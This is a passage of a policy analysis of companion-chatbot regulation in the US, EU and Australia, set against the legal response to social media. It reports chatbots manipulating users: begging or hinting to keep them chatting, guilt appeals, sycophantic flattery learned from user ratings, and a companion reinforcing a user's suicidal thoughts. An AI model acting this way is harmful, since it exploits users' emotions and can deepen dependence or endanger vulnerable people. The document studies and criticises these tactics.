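California (SB 243) and New York have laws specifically about companion chatbots. Fraser and colleagues describe California's law as closely following New York's, but the two differ on who can sue and what the company must tell users.

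| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Company must have a prevention protocol, publish it and refer users to crisis services | Company must have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services |
| Telling users it is not human | Required if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors also get a reminder at least every three hours | Required for all users at the start and at least every three hours |
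| Reminders to take a break | At least every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Sexual content | Company must take steps to keep it from known minors | No specific rule |
| Who can sue | Users injured by a violation | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | The user's loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT. It exempts products such as customer service bots and game characters that talk only about the game. New York's narrower definition covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

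Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that California's SB 243 lets users sue without waiting for a regulator. The $1,000 minimum in damages could make it worth suing over a harm that would otherwise be too small. But the user has to show that the company's violation caused the injury. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

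Neither law stops a company from flattering users, making them feel guilty for leaving or training its model to maximise return visits. People spend an average of two hours a day on Character.AI, so the typical user wouldn't see the three-hour reminders even if they did all their chatting in one sitting.

### Newer laws and federal proposals

Some newer measures address engagement more directly. Bernstein cites a March 2026 Washington state law that prohibits manipulative engagement features. It could apply to companion chatbots that beg users not to leave, depending on how courts interpret "manipulative". Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5 also restricts companion platforms.

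Legislators have proposed going further. A New York bill would stop chatbots from using emotional appeals on minors or remembering their personal information. Bills in Virginia and North Carolina would create a *duty of loyalty*, which requires a company to put users' interests ahead of its own in certain ways. Virginia's would bar companies from putting engagement and retention ahead of users' well-being, and North Carolina's would bar them from fostering emotional dependence. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and worries that companies will face conflicting rules from state to state.

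A federal law could solve that problem. Two Senate bills from 2025 would protect minors. The GUARD Act would ban them from using companion chatbots, and the CHAT Act would require parental consent.

The federal government could also override state laws without replacing their protections. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many state rules, but not those on child safety. Laws protecting adults from dependence may therefore be at greater risk than laws protecting children.

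### Notices and limits on design

In the earlier example of the user who counts half of the later harm, companies supply a chatbot set at 3.5, although he would be best off with 2. A notice helps only if it makes him count more of the harm. If it raises the share he counts from 0.5 to 0.6, companies will supply 3.2 and his welfare will rise from 1.75 to 2.56, well short of the maximum of 4.

A notice that a chatbot isn't human may achieve even less, since most users already know this. Break reminders could help people who have lost track of time, but they don't stop a company from making the rest of the conversation harder to leave.

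A legal limit on chatbot design applies to every company, so none loses customers to a more flattering rival. Since lawmakers can't set a numerical limit on how much a chatbot validates users, they have to ban specific features or impose a general duty on companies.

A list of banned tactics is easier to follow but also easier to evade. For example, a law that only banned chatbots from begging users to stay would still let them hint that they had one more thing to say, which worked better in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

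A general duty is harder to evade than a specific rule. Under a duty of loyalty, internal documents could show what a company was trying to maximise. OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users would give a regulator reason to ask how the company planned to reach it, though it wouldn't prove disloyalty. Fraser and colleagues also favour a broad duty, in their case a duty of care, because rules about specific harms leave the company's power over attached users largely intact.

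The disadvantage of a broad duty is that a company may not know what it requires. The company may then withhold useful help to be safe, as Ambrose fears.

### The case for recalls

Bernstein's plan for approvals and recalls would treat AI companions more like drugs and cars. A company would have to prove that a new companion was safe, and could bring back a recalled one after fixing it. The regulator might be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FTC or a new agency. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their products.

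The threat of a recall could matter even if regulators seldom ordered one. Most car and medical device recalls are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies cooperate partly because a regulator could force them to. A recall also puts all of a product's profit at risk, not just the profit from the harmful feature.

Suppose that a companion app earns $10 million a month and that a new feature would raise this to $11 million by making users more dependent. The feature is worth an extra $12 million a year. If the regulator withdraws the app for six months, the company loses $66 million. The feature is therefore a bad bet if it raises the yearly chance of a recall by more than:

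$12 million ÷ $66 million = 18%

By comparison, a penalty that only took back the extra $12 million would remove the incentive only if the company were certain to face it. A recall can also deter a company that can't afford to pay damages, as long as it expects future profits. A recall would do less to deter a company like Character.AI, which was losing money every month.

Bernstein points out that carmakers already carry out some recalls by sending an update over the internet, and a chatbot company could do the same. This would protect users quickly, but it would also make a recall cheaper for the company. If the company could fix the app in a day, it would lose only a day's profit and some goodwill, so the threat of a recall would be much weaker.

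Current law leaves most companion chatbots outside medical device regulation. The FDA treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company can usually avoid the rules by selling its chatbot as a friend. The Regulatory Review describes a narrower proposal by Carolyn Wheeler to have the FDA regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. Bernstein would instead judge a product by its effect on people's health, whatever its maker intended.

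### Objections to recalls

The most serious practical problem is deciding what counts as safe. Bernstein wants companies to show that a companion has guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. A regulator can test guardrails by simulating a suicidal user, but displacement is much harder to test. Even the trial by OpenAI and MIT couldn't show whether using ChatGPT made people socialise less. A regulator that demanded firm proof would in effect ban companions, while one that accepted an inconclusive trial might approve harmful ones.

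Bernstein replies that a refusal need not be final. The FDA sends back more than a third of drug applications, and most companies that reapply eventually get approval. But drug approval takes years, and a delay that long could keep users on the old model instead of a safer one.

Free speech is the main legal objection. Bernstein argues that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected speech. That claim relies too heavily on the ruling in *Garcia*, where Judge Conway left the question open before the case settled. Bernstein's better argument is that the First Amendment protects functional design less than expression. This argument supports a rule about memory or constant availability fairly well, but it is weaker support for a rule against excessive flattery, because a regulator would have to judge what the chatbot wrote.

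Bernstein describes bans on AI companions for minors as partial recalls and says they can work without keeping out every child, as long as companies design their products to exclude minors by default. But Bernstein rejects parental consent rules partly because children get around them, and children can evade age limits too. Stricter age checks would make evasion harder, but adults might then have to show identification before discussing private matters. Ambrose considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media regulation and prefers parental controls.

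Companies could also operate from abroad. Bernstein proposes that Apple and Google remove unsafe apps from their American stores, and notes that the United States has used payment companies to restrict online gambling. Some users would still reach foreign chatbots through a browser, but most companies would have a reason to comply because they want access to American app stores.

A recall could itself hurt people who are attached to their companion, as the distress over GPT-4o and Replika showed. Bernstein sees this as a reason to act before more people become attached. For those who already are, a regulator could order a gradual change instead of a sudden withdrawal, or let existing users keep the old version for a while, as Replika did. Keeping the old version would spare them a loss, but it would leave the people most at risk of dependence with the product the regulator considered unsafe.

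## European action against manipulative companion chatbots

European regulators have used privacy law to block and fine one companion app, Replika. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no law specifically about AI companions, although several general laws may cover them. The table separates the measures regulators have enforced from those they have not.

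| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Italy blocked Replika in 2023 and fined its maker in 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025, with no known case against a companion chatbot |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | ChatGPT entered the strictest tier in August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply |
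| Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| KIDS Act | A proposal since September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | A leaked draft |

### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved quickly at first. After journalists reported tests of Replika that showed risks to children, it ordered Luka, the American company that runs the app, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the order was in effect a ban, and Luka blocked access from Italy.

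The text of the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), gives two main grounds. First, Luka did not check users' ages. It asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and if a user then said she was a child, the chatbot carried on, sometimes with replies unsuitable for her age. Second, Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data or on what legal basis. Luka couldn't rely on a contract with them, because Italian law doesn't let children make one for a service like this.

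The order addresses manipulation only briefly. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and the Garante thought that a product that acts on people's moods could increase the risks to vulnerable users. But the order set no limit on how a companion chatbot could influence an adult's emotions.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions, including an age check at registration, an updated privacy policy and a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies. Luka said in July that it had met them. It also planned to offer Italians a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual conversation. Luka argued that asking for a payment card would help keep children out. That may be true, but charging for romance also gives a company a reason to encourage attachment.

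The Garante issued its final decision on 10 April 2025, 26 months after the ban, and announced a €5 million fine the following month in a press release, *AI* (2025). In *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), it found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data and had informed users poorly. Luka had also collected data it didn't need by letting in children whom the service was supposed to exclude. All of these are breaches of privacy law, and the Garante judged them as they stood on the day of the ban.

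The Garante also tested the age checks that Luka had added since then, and found several ways around them. A child who had registered with a false birthdate could later enter the real one and keep the account. Luka made rejected users wait 24 hours before trying again, but a child could avoid the wait by using a private browser window and a different email address. Luka had promised to detect children from what they wrote, but the app asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults.

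Luka appealed, and no outcome appears to be public. Such appeals can be slow. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge to a separate Garante fine in March 2026, more than 16 months after the Garante's decision.

The Garante also opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trains Replika's model. Luka had told it that training used people's reactions to messages, such as "love" or "meaningless", along with their ratings of conversations and snippets of the chats, after removing names and other identifiers. These reactions and ratings resemble the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI partly blamed for its sycophantic update of April 2025. But the inquiry is about whether Luka handles data lawfully, and a chatbot trained lawfully on people's ratings can still flatter them. The Garante does not appear to have published any findings.

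The case changed Replika, since Luka added age checks only after the ban, but it did much less about engagement tactics. In a 2025 audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika gave manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes. Luka could fix every problem the Garante listed and still have Replika send adults messages begging them to stay.

### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to addressing the problem. Article 5 bans some practices, including certain kinds of manipulation. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not design it with people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

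The ban on manipulation has three elements:

1. Technique: the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Distorted behaviour: these appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
3. Significant harm: this causes such harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave plays on guilt, and if it claims that it will suffer alone, that may be deceptive. The begging isn't subliminal, since the user reads every word. The company's best defence is that it didn't "purposefully" manipulate anyone, because it could argue that the model learned to beg from fiction or from users' ratings. This may not work, because under the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, which courts need not follow, the ban can cover manipulative techniques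 that a system has learned without anyone intending it.

The technique plausibly distorts behaviour too, and that effect is enough even if the company didn't intend it. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, begging kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell did. A company could answer that these people knew what was happening and soon left, so their judgement was intact.

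Significant harm is the hardest element to show. An extra 26 seconds every night adds up to about 2.6 hours a year, which is hardly a significant harm. But the act's preamble includes psychological harm and harm that accumulates over time. A regulator would have a much stronger case if a companion regularly kept someone up until three in the morning, or persuaded a suicidal user to keep chatting instead of phoning a friend. The regulator wouldn't have to wait for a death, but it would need evidence about users like these, most of which the company holds.

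Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A case would be easier under this ban if the companion were begging a 13-year-old. Long-term depression may count as a disability, but loneliness alone probably isn't enough.

Neither ban is likely to cover ordinary sycophancy. If a chatbot tells a man that his wife is to blame for their quarrel, a regulator would struggle to show that this was a manipulative technique rather than a bad opinion, or to trace the harm to his marriage to the chatbot.

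National authorities enforce Article 5, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. The Commission's AI Office can also supervise a chatbot that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with €10 million up to €700,000.

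These sums will deter companies only if they expect someone to enforce the ban, and no authority appears to have used Article 5 against a companion chatbot. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that a parliamentary committee has asked for firm enforcement of the act's rules against manipulative chatbots.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, the EU law on online platforms and search engines. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to face the law's strictest rules. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that these rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and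 that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of its service, meaning risks to society at large. Under the DSA these include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so the assessment should cover dependence and the handling of suicidal users. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance every year. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026).

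The DSA also lets approved researchers request a company's data to study these risks. This could matter more than the fines, because outsiders know little about how users fare after months of heavy use. Researchers could, for example, ask OpenAI for records showing whether its most attached users talk to ChatGPT more after its personality changes.

But the law doesn't fit emotional conversations well. Stan reported in July that the Commission planned to designate ChatGPT's search function. If OpenAI's duties apply only to search, they may not cover a user who confides in ChatGPT without searching for anything. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies to online platforms, such as social networks, but not to search engines. The Commission has used the DSA against addictive design, but its cases against Meta and TikTok concern platforms. It told Parliament that it had reached a preliminary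 finding against TikTok in February (European Commission, 2026).

The strictest rules also do not cover dedicated companion apps. Character.AI would fall far short of the user threshold even if all its users lived in the EU.

A company must publish its risk assessment and audit within three months of receiving the audit report. If OpenAI follows the timetable of the first services the Commission designated, its first reports will probably appear in early 2028.

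### Easier lawsuits over software

The new Product Liability Directive may help people after they have been harmed. It updates EU rules from 1985 that make manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each EU country has to write them into its own law, and some may be late.

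Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American judges still have to decide case by case whether a chatbot is a product, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*. But the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a company could argue that a chatbot's reply is information too. Conway made a similar distinction between the design of Character.AI's app and the ideas expressed within it.

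The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user who developed psychosis or severe depression from using a chatbot could claim for the illness itself, but someone who became lonelier, or whose marriage suffered after months of flattery, probably couldn't.

If victims show that their claim is plausible, a court will be able to order the company to disclose relevant documents, a power that many European courts have lacked. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, the victim need only show that this is likely. The court must then presume it, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

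This would not help every family. In the earlier example of 30 suicides, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one was only one in three, which a court probably would not accept as "likely", so a family would still need evidence such as a chat log.

The new rules won't apply to a chatbot that was already on the market unless the company changes it substantially. AI companies replace their models often, so many users may be covered fairly soon. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so the sums at stake will usually be smaller than in the United States.

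### The KIDS Act proposal

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is the first EU measure to target emotional dependence on chatbots directly. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors.

Article 14 of the proposal covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. A company therefore couldn't escape it by calling its product an assistant, which matters because many teenagers use ChatGPT as a companion. According to Roeingh, companies would have to do several things:

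- avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- by default, not use what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards
- not switch a chatbot on automatically, or display it prominently, inside a social network, video service or game

Small companies would be exempt from monitoring after release. This is a serious gap because small companies make many companion apps, and dependence may take months to develop.

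The proposal would bar children under 13 from having accounts on certain social media, but would leave parents to control their access to chatbots. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) doubts that parental control will work well, citing a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

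The survey also supports the focus on companions. Among teenagers who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. This resembles the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues measured for social media, though the survey relies on self-reports. Galissaire questions why the Commission is stricter about social media than about companions, and wants evidence for the difference.

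None of this is law yet. The proposal needs the agreement of EU countries, according to TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026), which was published shortly before it. The European Parliament must also approve the proposal and may ask for stricter rules. In an earlier resolution, Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

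### Defining and testing for dependence

The main criticism of Article 14 is that nobody knows exactly where attachment ends and dependence begins. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises to always be there. Each message seems harmless, but over several months the messages may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. They may also comfort a lonely teenager, and they could affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old.

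A company would have to predict all this before releasing its chatbot. It might not have designed the feature that causes the trouble, since training on people's ratings can make a model warm and agreeable without anyone planning it. Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training.

One reply is that regulators don't need to diagnose dependence to recognise designs that encourage it. Roeingh's own examples of worrying behaviour include a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A regulator can test for these behaviours, much as De Freitas and colleagues did when they audited how companion apps respond to goodbyes. One app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so a company can offer a companion that passes such a test.

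Companies could still train their chatbots to pass the test, for example by replacing begging with hints, so regulators would have to keep adding tactics to the list.

Longer trials could measure attachment itself, as Kirk and colleagues did in their four-week experiment on warmth. A regulator could require the largest companies to run a similar trial, but it would be slow, and giving children a version that might make them dependent would be hard to justify. The four-week experiment also showed how much difference warmth made, but lawmakers would have to decide how much attachment is too much.

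The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the single set of rules for companion and general chatbots but calls for clearly defined protections and independent verification. Independent checks would help because a company that profits from users' attachment has a reason to set a high threshold for what counts as dependence.

The limit on memory may reduce attachment, because a companion that remembers a child's favourite song or last argument feels more like a friend. But if a child mentioned suicide last night, a chatbot that has forgotten it may miss a warning sign today. The proposal's exception for safety addresses this, and it would probably allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries. Regulators would have to check that companies don't use the exception to keep memories that mainly make the chatbot more appealing.

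### Adults and the Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act would do little for adults, so their protection may depend largely on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. In a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, Goutbeek (2026) argues that the Digital Fairness Act should address chatbots funded by advertising. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and many rely on it for emotional support or relationship advice. Goutbeek thinks advertising will create the same incentives that made social media worse, and that users and regulators will find the harm harder to detect.

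According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), the draft would ban ten manipulative designs, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. A list like this is easy to enforce, but it may not include the tactics that companion chatbots use, in which case it would not help their users.

EU consumer law already bans one form of emotional pressure. Since 2005, its list of prohibited practices has included a trader telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that tells users it can't bear to be left alone makes a similar appeal, and lawmakers could add that to the list without defining dependence.

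The act was still a leaked draft on 9 November 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have formally proposed it since. Once it does, Parliament and the member states will have to agree on a text, and companies will probably then get time to comply.

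## How fast the response came, compared with social media

Lawsuits and laws came several times faster for chatbots than for social media, measured from when each became popular. The difference is much smaller when measured from the first widely reported death. Chatbots also change so quickly that even a response that seems fast can arrive after the company has withdrawn the model that caused the harm.

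### Two timelines

Each timeline starts when the leading product reached 100 million users, which took Facebook about four and a half years and ChatGPT about two months.

| First | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million users | August 2008 (Facebook) | January 2023 (ChatGPT) |
| Widely reported severe harm | January 2019 (death of Molly Russell) | March 2023 (death of a Belgian man) |
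| Major lawsuit | January 2022 | October 2024 |
| Ruling that let design claims proceed | October 2023 | May 2025 |
| Specific law signed | March 2023 (Utah) | May 2025 (New York) |
| Verdict or large settlement | March 2026 (verdicts) | January 2026 (settlement, sum undisclosed) |
| Design change ordered by a US court | August 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material on Instagram and other sites. Fraser and colleagues describe a Belgian man who died after a companion on the Chai app reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The mother of Selena Rodriguez, an 11-year-old American who had killed herself, brought the first major suit over social media's design. Megan Garcia brought the first major suit over a chatbot.

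The next table gives the months from three possible starting points to each later milestone, with social media first in each pair.

| Months until | From 100 million users | From first reported harm | From first major suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major suit | 161 and 21 | 36 and 19 | |
| Ruling on design claims | 182 and 28 | 57 and 26 | 21 and 7 |
| Specific law | 175 and 28 | 50 and 26 | 14 and 7 |
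| Verdict or large settlement | 211 and 36 | 86 and 34 | 50 and 15 |
| Court-ordered design change | 216 and 47+ | 91 and 45+ | 55 and 26+ |

The first law specific to chatbots came about six times faster than the first law specific to social media, measured from mass use, and about twice as fast measured from the first reported harm.

The choice of first harm is also debatable. In November 2007, newspapers reported the suicide of Megan Meier, a 13-year-old whom a neighbour had tormented through a fake MySpace account. Counting from those reports would lengthen social media's wait for a specific law from 50 months to 184. But Missouri responded within eight months by widening its harassment law, so legislators did act quickly on the harm as they understood it, which was bullying rather than website design. For chatbots, counting from October 2024, when Sewell Setzer's death became widely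 known, would cut the wait from 26 months to seven.

The row for verdicts and settlements overstates how much faster the response to chatbots was, because it compares jury verdicts against social media companies with a private settlement over chatbots. Snap and TikTok also settled a case for undisclosed sums in January 2026, 48 months after the first major suit over social media, compared with 15 months for the chatbot settlement. If the first verdict against a chatbot company takes as long as it did for social media, it will come in December 2028.

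Outside the United States, a regulator ordered a change much sooner. Italy's privacy regulator made Replika add age checks in 2023, within months of when ChatGPT reached 100 million users.

### The verdicts and settlement against Meta

Dozens of states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports 29 states in a joint federal case and eight that sued in their own courts. New Mexico brought its own suit that December.

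The first verdicts came in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn of the dangers, and awarded $6 million to a plaintiff called Kaley. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The state won far more than Kaley because it could count violations across all of Meta's users in New Mexico.

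On 6 August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. He found that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk. Meta must also adopt safety measures for teenagers over the next five years (Sinkewicz, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, 2026). But The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment. Much of the order concerns finding and reporting underage users. Meta said it would appeal both the order and the Los Angeles verdict.

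The joint federal case went to trial on 18 August and lasted just over a week. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general the day after the head of Instagram testified, leaving out only New Mexico and Florida, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed a court's approval.

Meta (2026) put the cost of settling at about $18 billion over ten years and guaranteed $12.7 billion of it. Gioino (2026) found in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* that the states' own figures are slightly lower and differ from one another. The $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

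The main changes for users under 18 are:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a block on both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent's permission to lift
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- no counts of likes, and no notifications during school hours except for direct messages and security alerts
- stronger checks to find children who lied about their age

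The time limit and the night block are stricter than anything American law requires of chatbots, but they don't apply to direct messages, so a teenager could still message friends all night. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* notes that teenagers must choose to turn off autoplay or leave the personalised feed. Many won't, since few people use the screen-time tools that phones and apps already offer. The deal also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford notes in an interview for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

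An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to its staff and raw data. But the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents won't be able to use them to judge whether the apps are safe.

The guaranteed payments are modest for a company of Meta's size. They average $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts at $201 billion. Meta may lose more money if teenagers spend less time on its apps, especially if they spend that time on a rival's.

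### Why full payment depends on TikTok and YouTube

Meta must pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make similar changes, with half depending on each company. According to Meta, each must adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay the states $5.3 billion of its own. Bansal and Hendrix report that the settlement also names Snap.

If the rivals agree, Meta's own rules also tighten to a daily limit of one hour per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

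Meta's stated reason for the condition is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The two chatbot companies in the earlier example faced the same problem, since neither could cut back on flattery alone without losing business to the other. The 1998 tobacco settlement took a different approach. Gioino explains that it let cigarette makers that had signed pay less if they lost market share to companies that hadn't.

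The condition gives the states a strong incentive to pursue TikTok and YouTube. If both companies joined, the states would collect $10.6 billion from them and another $5.3 billion from Meta. Meta's rivals have little reason to volunteer, because joining would cost them billions of dollars and reduce the time teenagers spend on their platforms. The plan relies on the threat of more lawsuits, and Connecticut's attorney general has already warned the three companies that they are next.

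Meta has publicly campaigned for its rivals to join, although their agreement would cost it $5.3 billion. It may think limits on TikTok and YouTube are worth that much, or it may want credit for asking while doubting that they will agree.

### Action in Europe and Australia

The European Commission is investigating some features that the American settlement did not address. *EU escalates Meta addictive design probe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a case against Meta under the Digital Services Act in May 2024 over infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. In July 2026, after 26 months, it reached a preliminary finding against the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. Meta can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of global sales, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue, which is close to what the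 American states will receive over ten years.

Australia has moved faster on chatbots than the EU, whose KIDS Act is still a proposal. In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered a code that covers companion chatbots. It took effect in March 2026. Companies must keep children away from sexual and self-harm content, and can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Fraser and colleagues praise the code's limits on access and its strong accountability rules, but want it to do more about harmful relationships between chatbots and their users.

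Australia passed its ban on social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, more than 16 years after Facebook reached 100 million users. Its chatbot code followed ten months later. Australia could act quickly on chatbots because a 2021 law had already given the regulator the power to register such codes.

### Why chatbots drew a faster response

The same bunching appears in the United States. Facebook reached 100 million users 173 months before ChatGPT did, but the first major suits came only 33 months apart, the first specific laws 26 months and the first rulings on design claims 19 months. Both products faced legal action that began in the early 2020s, and chatbots became popular as it was increasing. This suggests that the speed of the response to chatbots depended more on what lawyers and officials had ready than on anything about chatbots themselves.

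There is good evidence that social media cases had prepared the lawyers and states that sued chatbot companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented both Selena Rodriguez's mother and Megan Garcia. Of the 13 states known to have sued Character.AI or OpenAI in 2026, all but Florida also settled with Meta. Eight of them sued OpenAI seven weeks after that settlement. Their offices already had staff who knew how to argue that a design was addictive, and they had just seen Meta, a much larger company, pay to settle.

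Legislators also drew lessons from social media. JCOTS lists three: companies' voluntary promises had largely failed, scientific evidence alone could not provide timely solutions, and a lack of public data had delayed action. It notes that researchers still disagree about whether social media harms young people's mental health in general, yet it recommends legislating on chatbots before there is evidence that they cause such widespread harm. A legislature that doesn't wait for proof of harm across the population can act years earlier, but it is more likely to choose rules that don't work.

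Section 230 probably explains less of the difference than it seems to. It slowed the early cases against social media. In 2021, a federal appeals court had to overturn a dismissal under Section 230 before parents could proceed with a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230's protection, but the ruling in Garcia's case doesn't discuss it, so their weaker claim can't directly explain why that ruling came so quickly. The judge also had only one family's case, while the judges in the social media litigation had to organise hundreds of claims first.

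Chat logs may have helped families more than social media data did. The inquest into Molly Russell's death ended almost five years after she died, partly because her family had struggled to get her data from the social media companies. Adam Raine's parents found his chatbot conversations on his phone and sued within about four months of his death. But the logs don't seem to have sped up the first suits. Rodriguez's mother sued over social media six months after her daughter's death, and Garcia sued over a chatbot eight months after her son's.

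Children's deaths helped bring about the response to both products, so sympathetic victims can't explain why the response to chatbots came faster. Among the social media victims, Russell was 14, the same age as Setzer, and Rodriguez was 11.

### Whether months are the right measure

Comparing response times in months makes sense only if chatbots and social media spread and change at similar speeds. ChatGPT has spread much faster than Facebook did, so each month of delay can expose more new people to harm. New York enacted its companion chatbot law in May 2025, but the law didn't take effect until November. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between April and November.

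A rough way to allow for this is to count *user-years*, the number of users multiplied by the years they spent with the product before the first specific law. Facebook had about 3 billion monthly users when Utah acted, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when New York did. If both had grown steadily from 100 million, the totals would be:

Facebook: 1.55 billion average users × 14.6 years = 22.6 billion user-years

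ChatGPT: 0.3 billion average users × 2.3 years = 0.7 billion user-years

By this measure, the response to chatbots came about 30 times sooner. The figures mix monthly and weekly users and leave out every other app, but the gap is so large that it would remain even after substantial corrections. The measure also doesn't account for how harmful each hour of use is, which nobody knows.

Measured in product cycles, the response looks slower. OpenAI released and retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits against the company, before any case went to trial.

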